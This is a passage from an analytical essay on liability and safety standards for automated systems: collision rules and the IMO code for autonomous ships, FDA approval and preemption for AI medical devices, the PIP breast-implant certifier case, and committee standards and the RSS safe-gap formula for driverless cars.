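When two engine-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action" to keep well clear. Under Rule 17, the other ship, called the stand-on ship, must at first keep its course and speed, which makes it predictable. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not acting properly, and it must do so once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. The officer on watch has to judge when each of these points has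 been reached.

Under Rule 2 of the COLREGs, following the other rules does not excuse a ship that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. A ship may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Seafarers' custom can therefore add to a ship's duties under the code. American courts mostly decided case by case that complying with a technical standard is not a complete defence, whereas the governments that agreed the COLREGs wrote the same principle into the text.

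### A bell in the fog

In June 1869 the *Mary Troop*, a British sailing ship carrying iron to New York, was in dense fog about 200 miles from Sandy Hook. The law required a sailing ship to blow a foghorn when under way and to ring a bell when not. The *Mary Troop* was moving at about a mile an hour, and its crew rang a bell, although they had a good foghorn aboard. The steamer *Pennsylvania* came out of the fog at seven knots and cut the ship in two. Six people drowned.

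The US Supreme Court blamed both ships for the collision in *The Pennsylvania* (1873). The steamer's fault was a matter of judgement, because the rules of the time required a "moderate speed" in fog. The Court said this might have no precise definition, but that a ship should go more slowly as the risk of meeting others rises. The steamer was on a busy route, and its crew could see no further than the ship's length. Its master testified that it would not steer straight at a lower speed. The Court gave more weight to another shipmaster, who had once crossed the Atlantic on it as a passenger, at about four knots, and had noticed no trouble with the steering. The Court added that even if the master was right, the steamer should have stopped and waited.

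The *Mary Troop* had plainly broken a rule, but its owners argued that this made no difference because a bell could be heard further away than a horn. Witnesses disagreed about that, and the Court refused to settle it. Congress had chosen the horn, and a bell wrongly signalled to other ships that the *Mary Troop* was not under way. The Court then laid down what lawyers call the Pennsylvania rule. A ship that has broken a statutory rule meant to prevent collisions must show that its fault "could not have been" a cause of the collision. Showing that the fault probably was not a cause is not enough. Nobody could prove what the steamer's lookouts would have heard if the *Mary Troop*'s crew had blown a horn, so the Court divided the damages equally.

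This presumption is harsher than negligence per se, which normally leaves the injured party to prove that the breach caused the harm. The Court thought it was necessary to make ships obey the rules. But the presumption can also lead courts to blame a ship whose breach made no difference. In a case brought by the cargo owners, British courts held the steamer alone responsible for the same collision, although they had less evidence.

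The presumption makes most sense for a clear rule like the one about foghorns, because a crew can know in advance whether it is complying. It makes less sense for "ample time", which a court usually judges only after a collision, when it is tempting to conclude that any action that failed came too late. If the court also presumes that the lateness caused the collision, the owner has almost no defence left. That would be a good reason to confine the presumption to clear duties.

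### Dividing the loss by degree of fault

The Pennsylvania rule was especially costly because American courts divided the damage equally whenever both sides were at fault, however unequal their faults. Learned Hand called equal division a "vestigial relic", but only the Supreme Court or Congress could get rid of it.

In *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the loss from a maritime accident should be divided by degree of fault. The tanker *Mary A. Whalen* had run aground outside New York Harbor one night in December 1968. A Coast Guard light on a breakwater had gone out, but the captain had also turned towards what he thought was the open sea without checking his position, although he had radar, a chart and a searchlight. The trial court put 25 per cent of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75 per cent on the tanker, but the existing rule required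 each to bear half the loss. Dividing the loss by fault, as other major maritime nations had long done, would reduce the Coast Guard's share of a $1 million loss from $500,000 to $250,000. Courts still divide the loss equally if the faults are equal or if there is no fair way to compare them.

The Court reasoned that this gives ships a better incentive, because the heaviest penalty falls on the conduct most likely to cause harm. It also criticised combining equal division with the Pennsylvania rule, because together they could make a ship pay half the damage for a minor breach. It did not abolish the presumption, but a ship that cannot rebut it should now pay only in proportion to its fault.

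### The code for autonomous ships

The COLREGs assume that people are on the bridge. Rule 5, for instance, requires a lookout "by sight and hearing". In May 2026 the IMO adopted an additional code, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), for ships controlled by computers or people ashore. IMO committees had been studying the subject since 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

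The MASS Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next steps. A working group due to be re-established in December 2026 will plan an "experience-building phase" in which governments try the code out. The IMO intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. That gives governments some years to gather experience of accidents before the code becomes binding.

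Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), an applicant describes how the ship will operate and defines its operational envelope, meaning what the ship can do safely and under what conditions. Each automated system also has its own operational design domain, which sets limits such as a maximum wave height. The applicant assesses the risks, agrees evaluation criteria with the maritime authority of the country whose flag the ship will fly, and tests the ship before receiving a certificate. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the applicant has planned and tested.

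A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene, but may be ashore in a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard. The code sets no maximum number of ships per remote operator. It only gives the example that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the approval.

The MASS Code mostly sets goals for avoiding collisions. Autonomous ships should obey the COLREGs and have no privileges over conventional ships. Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", based on an assessment of the risk, and should not create another intolerable danger. The code doesn't specify a passing distance or reaction time. Its general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Standards bodies also influence the details, because footnotes refer applicants to technical standards on risk assessment and software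 safety from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

There is a good case for setting goals here, because a passing distance that is cautious in a harbour might be reckless in the open ocean, and the technology is changing quickly. But this leaves each applicant to negotiate the numbers with a national authority. Shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly, so an authority that insists on wide margins may lose ships to one that does not. The IMO could reduce this problem by using the trial phase to collect and publish the numbers that authorities accept.

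The code also calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. These could be important evidence under the Pennsylvania rule. If an autonomous ship failed to sound a signal, its owner might use the logs to prove that the other ship was already turning away. But the logs would not show what the other ship's officer would have done after hearing the signal, and the owners of the *Mary Troop* lost on that question.

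### Turning the rules into software

A ship's officer can judge what "ample time" means, but a computer needs a number or a formula. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a 2026 review, lists interpreting the COLREGs and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges for autonomous collision avoidance.

Researchers have to choose numbers even to decide which rule applies. Under Rule 14, two engine-driven ships that meet on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" must both turn to starboard. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which describes software that monitors compliance with the rules, treats an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches from within 10 degrees of straight ahead on either side. Other researchers have used 5 or 15 degrees. If another ship approaches from 8 degrees to port (left), software with a limit of 10 or 15 degrees would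 turn its ship to starboard, while software with a limit of 5 would treat the encounter as a crossing in which its ship is the stand-on ship, and hold course. Under Rule 14, a ship in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on, which is an argument for the wider limits.

Many researchers then train the software by reinforcement learning, in which it steers through simulated encounters and learns to manoeuvre in ways that score well. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), the score is the sum of seven terms. The software gains points for progress towards its destination and for arriving. It loses points for using the controls heavily, pointing away from the destination, straying from its normal speed, entering protected zones and breaking the COLREGs, which the researchers wrote as a logical formula. Checking that formula properly requires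 a record of the whole voyage, but a single penalty at the end would make it hard for the software to learn which manoeuvre was wrong. The researchers therefore check a shortened version of the formula repeatedly during the voyage.

The sizes of the rewards matter too. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), which trains software for uncrewed boats, awards 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 300 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. Suppose these were the only terms, and the software could either press on with a probability *p* of colliding or wait until time ran out. Pressing on has an expected score of

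200 × (1 − *p*) − 300 × *p* = 200 − 500*p*,

which is better than −50 whenever *p* is below 0.5. The software would therefore accept a 49 per cent chance of a collision to avoid being late. The researchers do not rely on these terms alone. They also deduct points as an encounter becomes closer and more imminent, and after training a separate safety layer checks each action before the boat carries it out. Still, the example shows how a few round numbers can imply a trade-off between safety and delay that no careful officer would accept.

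Other researchers use a planner, which compares possible routes and picks the one that scores best. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) tested one in simulated waters with shallow areas, first against a single ship approaching head-on, then against one ship head-on and another crossing from starboard. In the first test, the planner's ship travelled about 7,840 metres without slowing down and came no closer than about 552 metres to the other ship. In the second, it also stayed more than 550 metres away. The results are encouraging, but they come from only a few encounters. The 550 metres was a result of the tests, not a limit drawn from the COLREGs, and it may not be a safe distance for two large ships in fog.

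### One crossing, worked through

A designer's choice of passing distance gives "ample time" a numerical meaning. Suppose software is steering a ship north at 7 metres per second, about 14 knots. A second ship, with an officer on watch, is heading west at the same speed, on the first ship's starboard side. Both will reach the same point at the same moment. The northbound ship has to give way, and its software plans to turn to starboard and pass behind the second ship.

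If the ships are a distance *D* apart when the northbound ship turns by an angle *θ*, and the other ship holds its course, they will pass at a minimum distance of

*D* × sin(*θ*/2).

The half-angle appears because the ships have equal speeds, so when one turns by *θ*, the direction of their relative motion changes by *θ*/2.

If the designer has set a minimum passing distance of 1,000 metres and the ship turns by 30 degrees, it has to turn while the two ships are still about 3,900 metres apart (sin 15° is about 0.26), six and a half minutes before they would collide. With a minimum of 500 metres, it can turn as late as about 1,900 metres, with just over three minutes left. A turn of only 10 degrees at about 11,500 metres would also keep the ships 1,000 metres apart, but the other officer might not notice it, and under Rule 8 a change of course should be readily apparent. A real ship would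 have to start earlier in every case, because it takes time to turn.

The figures of 500 and 1,000 metres come from the designer, not from the COLREGs or the MASS Code. For a ship that goes through the MASS approval process, the flag country's authority may review the choice. Sometimes the choice is less obvious. The planner in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) penalises failing to give way to a vessel on the starboard side, but only if that vessel is within a set radius. If the radius were 1,500 metres in this crossing and the ship waited until that distance to make its 30-degree turn, the ships would pass about 390 metres apart.

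The setting also affects what the second ship's officer does. When the ships are 3,000 metres apart, a northbound ship with the 1,000-metre setting has already turned, but one with the 500-metre setting is still heading for the collision point. The officer may reasonably conclude that the northbound ship is not going to give way, and Rule 17 then permits the officer to manoeuvre. Both ships might turn at about the same time, with each turn planned on the assumption that the other ship would hold its course. So a passing distance that works in a simulation may be too small at sea if it makes the software act later than officers on other ships expect.

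If the ships did collide, a court would have to decide whether the software had acted in ample time. The authority's approval would probably help the owner but would be unlikely to settle the matter, since Rule 2 also requires the precautions that seafarers ordinarily take. The owner would have a stronger case if the designer had based the distance on records of how crewed ships pass each other in those waters and tested the software against ships that turn unexpectedly.

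## Medical devices: when regulatory approval displaces the jury

A court can still find that the owner of an autonomous ship was careless after an authority has approved the ship, but for some medical devices, approval ends most of the lawsuit before a jury hears it. In the United States, this depends on how the device reached the market. The U.S. Supreme Court set the rule in two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic, *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

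### Approval and clearance

Until 1976, the states supervised new medical devices more or less as they liked. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths and led to thousands of lawsuits. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II powered wheelchairs, and Class III replacement heart valves.

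A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer sends the FDA every safety study it knows of or should know of, a full description of the device's design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks and approves the device if it finds a reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. It can approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are worse. Under a related procedure, the FDA allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

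The other route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Congress had let existing devices stay on the market in 1976, and it created this route so that their makers would not have a monopoly while newer products waited for review. According to figures given to Congress in 1987, FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for approval and 20 hours on one for clearance. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32.

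The Act also has a preemption clause, which bars states from imposing a "requirement" relating to a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for that device. Congress did not specify whether a jury's verdict counts as a requirement.

### Why clearance left lawsuits open

In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA of a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA cleared it by the end of November. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

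The Supreme Court let all her claims go ahead. On the design claim, it reasoned that the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form and had only compared it with older leads. If those were dangerous, the new one might be too. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance was not official approval and that advertising it as approval would be misleading.

Lohr also complained about how Medtronic had made the lead and what it had told doctors. The FDA had rules on manufacturing and labelling, but they were much the same for almost every device. A narrow majority held that these general rules did not displace Florida's equally general duty to take care. The result might have been different if the FDA had weighed the competing considerations for this type of device and told manufacturers what to do.

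Justice Breyer voted with the majority but thought that verdicts could sometimes count as requirements. He imagined a federal rule that a hearing aid must have a two-inch wire. A state agency plainly could not demand a one-inch wire instead, and he thought it would be odd if a single jury could do so by finding the longer wire negligent. Four other justices agreed with him on this point, which became decisive twelve years later.

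### Why approval closed most of them

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery. The label advised against using it in arteries as heavily calcified as Riegel's and set a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

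This catheter had premarket approval, and eight of the nine justices held that federal law preempted claims that it should have been safer. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that the FDA had reviewed this particular device for safety and that Medtronic had to build it almost exactly as described in its application. A New York verdict that the design was defective would therefore add a requirement to the federal ones.

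Scalia also argued that juries are badly placed to make these decisions, because they see the patient whom a design has harmed and never meet the patients it has helped. The argument also applies to AI. Suppose software checks 10,000 brain scans, of which 100 show bleeding. On one setting it catches 92 of the bleeds and raises 300 false alarms. On a more sensitive setting it catches 96 but raises 1,500 false alarms. A regulator might prefer the first setting because false alarms delay other patients' care. The software would then miss four bleeds that the other setting would have caught, and any of those four patients could show a jury a feasible safer design. Nobody in court would represent the patients whose care the extra 1,200 false alarms would have delayed.

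That is a real risk, but the manufacturer can call experts to describe the absent patients, and both the Hand formula and the risk-utility test allow for them. The FDA's review also has a weakness, because the agency has to decide before a device is in wide use. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had written that even the most thorough review may miss problems.

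Ginsburg argued mainly that Congress had not meant the Act to end patients' lawsuits. Congress passed it to protect patients, at a time when the Dalkon Shield lawsuits were well known, and none of its members had suggested ending such suits. The Act gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace them. She thought the clause was meant to control state approval systems like California's. She also pointed out that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet most courts had let patients sue over approved drugs.

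Justice Stevens agreed with Justice Ginsburg about why Congress wrote the clause, but he voted with the majority because the word "requirement" was broad enough to cover tort duties. His view seems the fairest reading of the case because it accepts both her better account of the history and the majority's more natural reading of the text.

Ginsburg would have let manufacturers offer FDA approval as evidence of care and barred only claims that actually conflicted with the approval. That rule might have made little difference to Medtronic, since Riegel's doctor had gone against the label twice. She also noted that the ruling did not settle what happens when evidence of a defect appears only after approval. That gap could matter for AI software, which may perform worse as a hospital's scanners or patients change.

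### Suing over a broken federal rule

Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. If a factory makes a catheter's wall thinner than the approved design specifies, a verdict for the patient adds nothing to what federal law already required. Riegel made such a claim, alleging that Medtronic had not made his catheter to federal standards, but the judge rejected it before trial.

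Parallel claims are narrow. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because policing that deception is the agency's job. So a patient's claim must rest on conduct that breaks a federal rule and that state law would treat as wrongful even without that rule.

Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about how specific the federal rule behind a patient's claim must be. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), one court let a patient with a hip implant rely on the FDA's general manufacturing rules. Another court rejected similar claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart leads that year. The stricter approach is hard on patients because much of an approval file is confidential. A patient may be unable to name the specification the company violated until the court orders it to hand over its documents, and may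 lose the case before then.

Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. Under *Riegel*, however, compliance is nearly always conclusive for the design of an approved device, so the patient's best hope is to prove non-compliance.

### How committee standards enter the FDA's review

Under a 1997 statute, the FDA can recognise all or part of a standard written by an outside body, and it publishes a list of the standards it has recognised. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to a recognised standard, which reduces the test data it has to submit on the points covered. The FDA can still ask for the evidence behind the declaration.

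Two recognised standards matter particularly for software. IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains medical software, and ISO 14971 covers how it identifies and controls risks. Neither sets an acceptable error rate for a program that reads scans. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and check the device against them. The FDA's reviewers have to decide whether those criteria are good enough.

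FDA recognition alone does not make a standard compulsory, and a manufacturer may prove safety in another way. But the FDA can also write a standard into its rules. Since February 2026, its quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard written by a committee, so companies must now follow it as federal law. The FDA can also require a particular device to comply with a performance standard as a condition of approval.

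If a patient sues, a company that voluntarily followed a recognised standard to get clearance could hardly argue that the FDA had imposed a requirement on its device. Following the standard would be evidence of care, but it wouldn't give the company immunity. A standard written into the conditions of approval is more likely to preempt a claim that the company should have done something else. It also gives the patient a specific rule to cite if the company broke it.

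### Updating an AI device

Device regulation assumes that a product stays much the same after review. AI developers want to retrain their models on new data, but under the ordinary rules a significant change can require another application. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans to avoid this in 2019, and Congress authorised them in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a manufacturer can include such a plan in its original application and, if the FDA accepts it, make the planned changes without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective.

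The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan lets it retrain the model on images from new brands of X-ray machine. Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a set of test images not used for training, and raise false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of the images without a collapsed lung. If a retrained model finds 97 per cent but raises false alarms on 10 per cent, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to add pneumonia detection, because the FDA has not agreed to that change.

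The company therefore has to justify its acceptable failure rate to the FDA before it knows how the next version will perform. Chatbot developers usually choose that rate themselves. Agreeing on the rate in advance also avoids hindsight bias, although the company and the FDA may still agree on a bad one.

If the device had premarket approval, the company would argue that *Riegel* protects an update made within the plan as much as the original version. Releasing the model with the 10 per cent false-alarm rate would break a federal requirement, so an injured patient might have a parallel claim. If the device had only clearance, following the plan would not bar a lawsuit, but the plan would give the jury a benchmark that the company had proposed.

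IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) cites research that found manufacturers made little use of these plans for devices authorised between 2023 and 2025.

### Which route most AI devices take

Almost all AI devices reach the market through clearance. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, sorted the FDA's own list of AI-enabled devices by application number on 5 September 2026, with these results:

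| Route | Entries | Share | Claims that the design was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% | Usually open under *Lohr* |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | Less settled |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | Usually barred under *Riegel* |

De Novo is an FDA route to market for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent already on the market. The FDA used it in 2018 to authorize IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing the image. The agency may attach special controls to such a device, and a manufacturer could argue that these are specific enough to preempt some claims.

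The shares look reliable. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, independently counted 1,430 entries to the end of 2025 and found the same 96.2 per cent. The totals are less exact because the FDA cautions that its list is incomplete, and a product can appear more than once if its manufacturer obtained a new authorisation for an updated version.

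So the makers of most AI devices cannot rely on *Riegel*, and some may not even be able to tell the jury about their clearance. In a 2016 case over pelvic mesh made by C. R. Bard, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude evidence of 510(k) clearance, because clearance was weak evidence of safety and might have misled the jurors. The court also upheld the jury's award of $2 million in damages against Bard, most of it punitive.

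Courts have some reason to be cautious about FDA clearance. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The other devices may well help patients, and manufacturers may have unpublished test results, but a jury judging one of these devices would often face a question that the FDA had not answered. The lack of evidence also makes it harder for a patient to prove that the software caused the injury.

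As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device that uses generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should test such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without any link to treating or preventing disease, is not legally a device. A company that sells a wellness chatbot on that basis avoids FDA review but gives up any chance of preemption.

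### How the rule changes what doctors do

Courts used to judge many American doctors by the practices of other doctors in their area, and the patient had to find one of those local doctors to testify. Many states later replaced this locality rule with a national standard of care. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) used those changes to test whether doctors respond to the law.

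Frakes measured how far each state's use of various treatments and tests was from the national average. He compared how that gap changed in states that adopted a national standard with how it changed in states that did not change their rule at the time. The gap shrank by 30 to 50 per cent after a state adopted the standard. For example, if a state had 30 caesareans per 100 births and the national average was 20, a reduction of that size would bring the state's rate down to between 25 and 27. Where doctors had used a treatment less than average, they began to use it more.

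The new rule made doctors practise more alike, but he found no evidence that it changed patients' health, as one might expect when a rule replaces one custom with another. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and two colleagues found the same convergence in county surgery rates, and a stronger effect in rural counties.

Most research on malpractice law looks at caps on damages, which have had modest effects on how doctors practise. Frakes and Jena argue that this research understates how much the law can change practice, because a cap limits the damages for a mistake but still lets custom define what a mistake is. If they are right, the wording of a standard for doctors who use AI may matter more than the size of the awards.

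### How it changes what companies make

Liability can also drive companies out of a market. In the 1980s, a small firm called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a little Teflon, bought from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants.

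*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used this episode as a natural experiment, comparing patenting in medical implants with patenting in other technologies before and after the suppliers' legal risk rose. Patenting in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny part of the polymer business, so a supplier lost little by leaving, while the implant makers lost a material they needed. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of such materials some protection from lawsuits. An AI company that sells a general-purpose model to a small device maker might stop selling to it for the same reason DuPont left the implant market.

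Lawsuits against the device makers themselves have had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Their data covered 37 large groups of lawsuits, with 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms. During a group of lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced new products about 40 per cent more slowly in the category concerned. Product introductions in their other categories did not slow, their patenting did not fall, and the rate of new products recovered once the litigation ended. Devices introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones.

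The same study is the best available evidence on the effects of *Riegel* itself. Litigation over approved devices declined after 2008, and so did the slowdown in new products that litigation causes. Galasso and Luo treat this as a benefit for innovation, but the decline in lawsuits probably also reduced the pressure on firms to make safer devices, since their other results suggest that lawsuits create such pressure. The study's main gap is that it does not measure whether approved devices became less safe after the ruling.

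Less liability does not always mean more innovation. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reported that Galasso and Luo had found 14 per cent fewer medical device patents in states that limited malpractice liability. The likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less need for devices that reduce their risk. The effect therefore depends on who faces the liability. The threat of lawsuits can create demand for safer products among doctors, but it can also stop those products from being made if it falls on a supplier with little at stake.

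### Europe: the breast implants and their certifier

In Europe, no central agency like the FDA approves medical devices. For riskier devices, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to certify compliance with EU law. Certification allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU. Neither the certificate nor compliance with a harmonised standard protects the manufacturer from patients' claims in the way that *Riegel* does.

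The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, reviewed the design file and audited the company's quality system. PIP described medical-grade silicone in its documents but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before announced audits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. The company collapsed, and a French court later sent its founder to prison.

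With PIP insolvent, the women needed someone else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have found that PIP was not buying enough of the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body.

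In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the EU rules were meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could claim compensation from the notified body.

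Schmitt then lost in Germany because the courts found no warning signs that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to investigate. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the firm in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021. Courts thus reached different results on the same audits of the same factory, much as courts in different American states can on the same design defect.

The ruling also left notified bodies with little reason to look for warning signs, because they had to act only on such signs and were paid by the manufacturer. The EU partly addressed this in its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples from the factory's production. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover to pay for the harm their devices might cause, so patients depend less on finding a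 solvent notified body to sue.

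## Automated driving: safety norms written by committees

American carmakers certify for themselves that their new cars meet federal safety standards, and do not need an agency's approval to sell them. None of those standards covers how driving software should behave. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes them, has called it premature to set one for automated vehicles. Committees at ISO, UL and IEEE have written voluntary standards instead, and governments have started to compare the software with a careful human driver. Most of these documents give engineers little help in deciding how much space a driverless car should leave behind the car in front.

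### What the three main standards ask for

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The developer has to look for conditions like these, improve the design or restrict where the car operates, and then test until the remaining risk meets criteria the developer has set. The developer must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and argue that few remain. An engineer working on following distance might investigate whether glare or spray makes the car misjudge the gap.

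UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead on a dry motorway. The argument could be that the car always leaves enough room to stop and detects braking within half a second, and the evidence would be results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The standard lists what a safety case should address and gives criteria for an independent assessor, but it does not prescribe an engineering method or a minimum following distance.

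IEEE 2846, published in 2022, deals more directly with driving. To judge whether a gap is safe, software has to assume something about other people, such as how hard the driver in front might brake. The standard sets out a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. It requires engineers to assume some limit on the front car's braking but doesn't specify what that limit should be.

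ISO 21448 and UL 4600 prescribe a process, and IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a behavioural rule needs without setting their values. Two developers could follow all three standards and build cars that leave very different gaps to other vehicles. This was largely deliberate. When the engineering society SAE began work on metrics for automated driving in 2018, it planned to leave the pass marks to regulators and the market. Companies also had an interest in the result. An Intel employee chaired the IEEE committee when Intel owned Mobileye, whose safety model needs the kind of assumptions the standard lists. Leaving the values open at least kept one company's preferences from becoming the norm.

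### Have any companies committed to them?

The law professor Gary Marchant surveyed these standards in 2025 and found that no manufacturer of automated vehicles had publicly committed to conform to any of them, although carmakers' experts had helped to write them and companies often praised them. Companies readily adopt compatibility standards, because a plug is useless if it doesn't fit a socket. But following a safety standard costs money, and if a company publicly promises to follow one, a plaintiff's lawyer can quote that promise against it.

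Marchant proposes that courts reward compliance by granting partial protection from liability. Avraham's February 2026 review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, still described conformance as something courts could encourage. It is unclear whether any manufacturer has made a full commitment since. The trucking company Aurora has said it drew on UL 4600 for its safety case, but this is weaker than a commitment to conform to the standard.

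The lack of commitment weakens the standards in court. A plaintiff can show a jury what a committee of experts recommended, but can't easily call it the custom of the industry. Avraham also notes that a company may follow one standard and ignore another, and that many standards are copyrighted and behind a paywall, so it can be difficult even to show a jury the text. When Marchant wrote, no outside body certified compliance with any of the automated-vehicle standards, so a jury would have had to rely on the two sides' experts.

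### A formula for the safe gap

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has published a model for calculating a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. A driver who prepared for everything that other people might conceivably do could not drive at all, so RSS requires a car to prepare only for the worst behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable.

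When one car follows another, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and might even be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes too. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*r*) − *u*²/(2*f*).

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most *a* during that time, then brakes at a rate of at least *r*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *f*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

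Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime, and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². If the engineer assumes that the rear car will brake at 4 m/s², the safe gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 metres.

If the engineer assumes 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 38.5 and the safe gap is only 24 metres.

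The formula is ordinary physics, but somebody has to decide how hard the rear car should be ready to brake, and here that decision changes the gap by 19 metres. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 2,500 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,500 at the longer one. But the shorter gap relies on sharp braking in an emergency, which is harder on the passengers and on whoever is behind, and the tyres may not grip well enough to brake that hard on a wet road.

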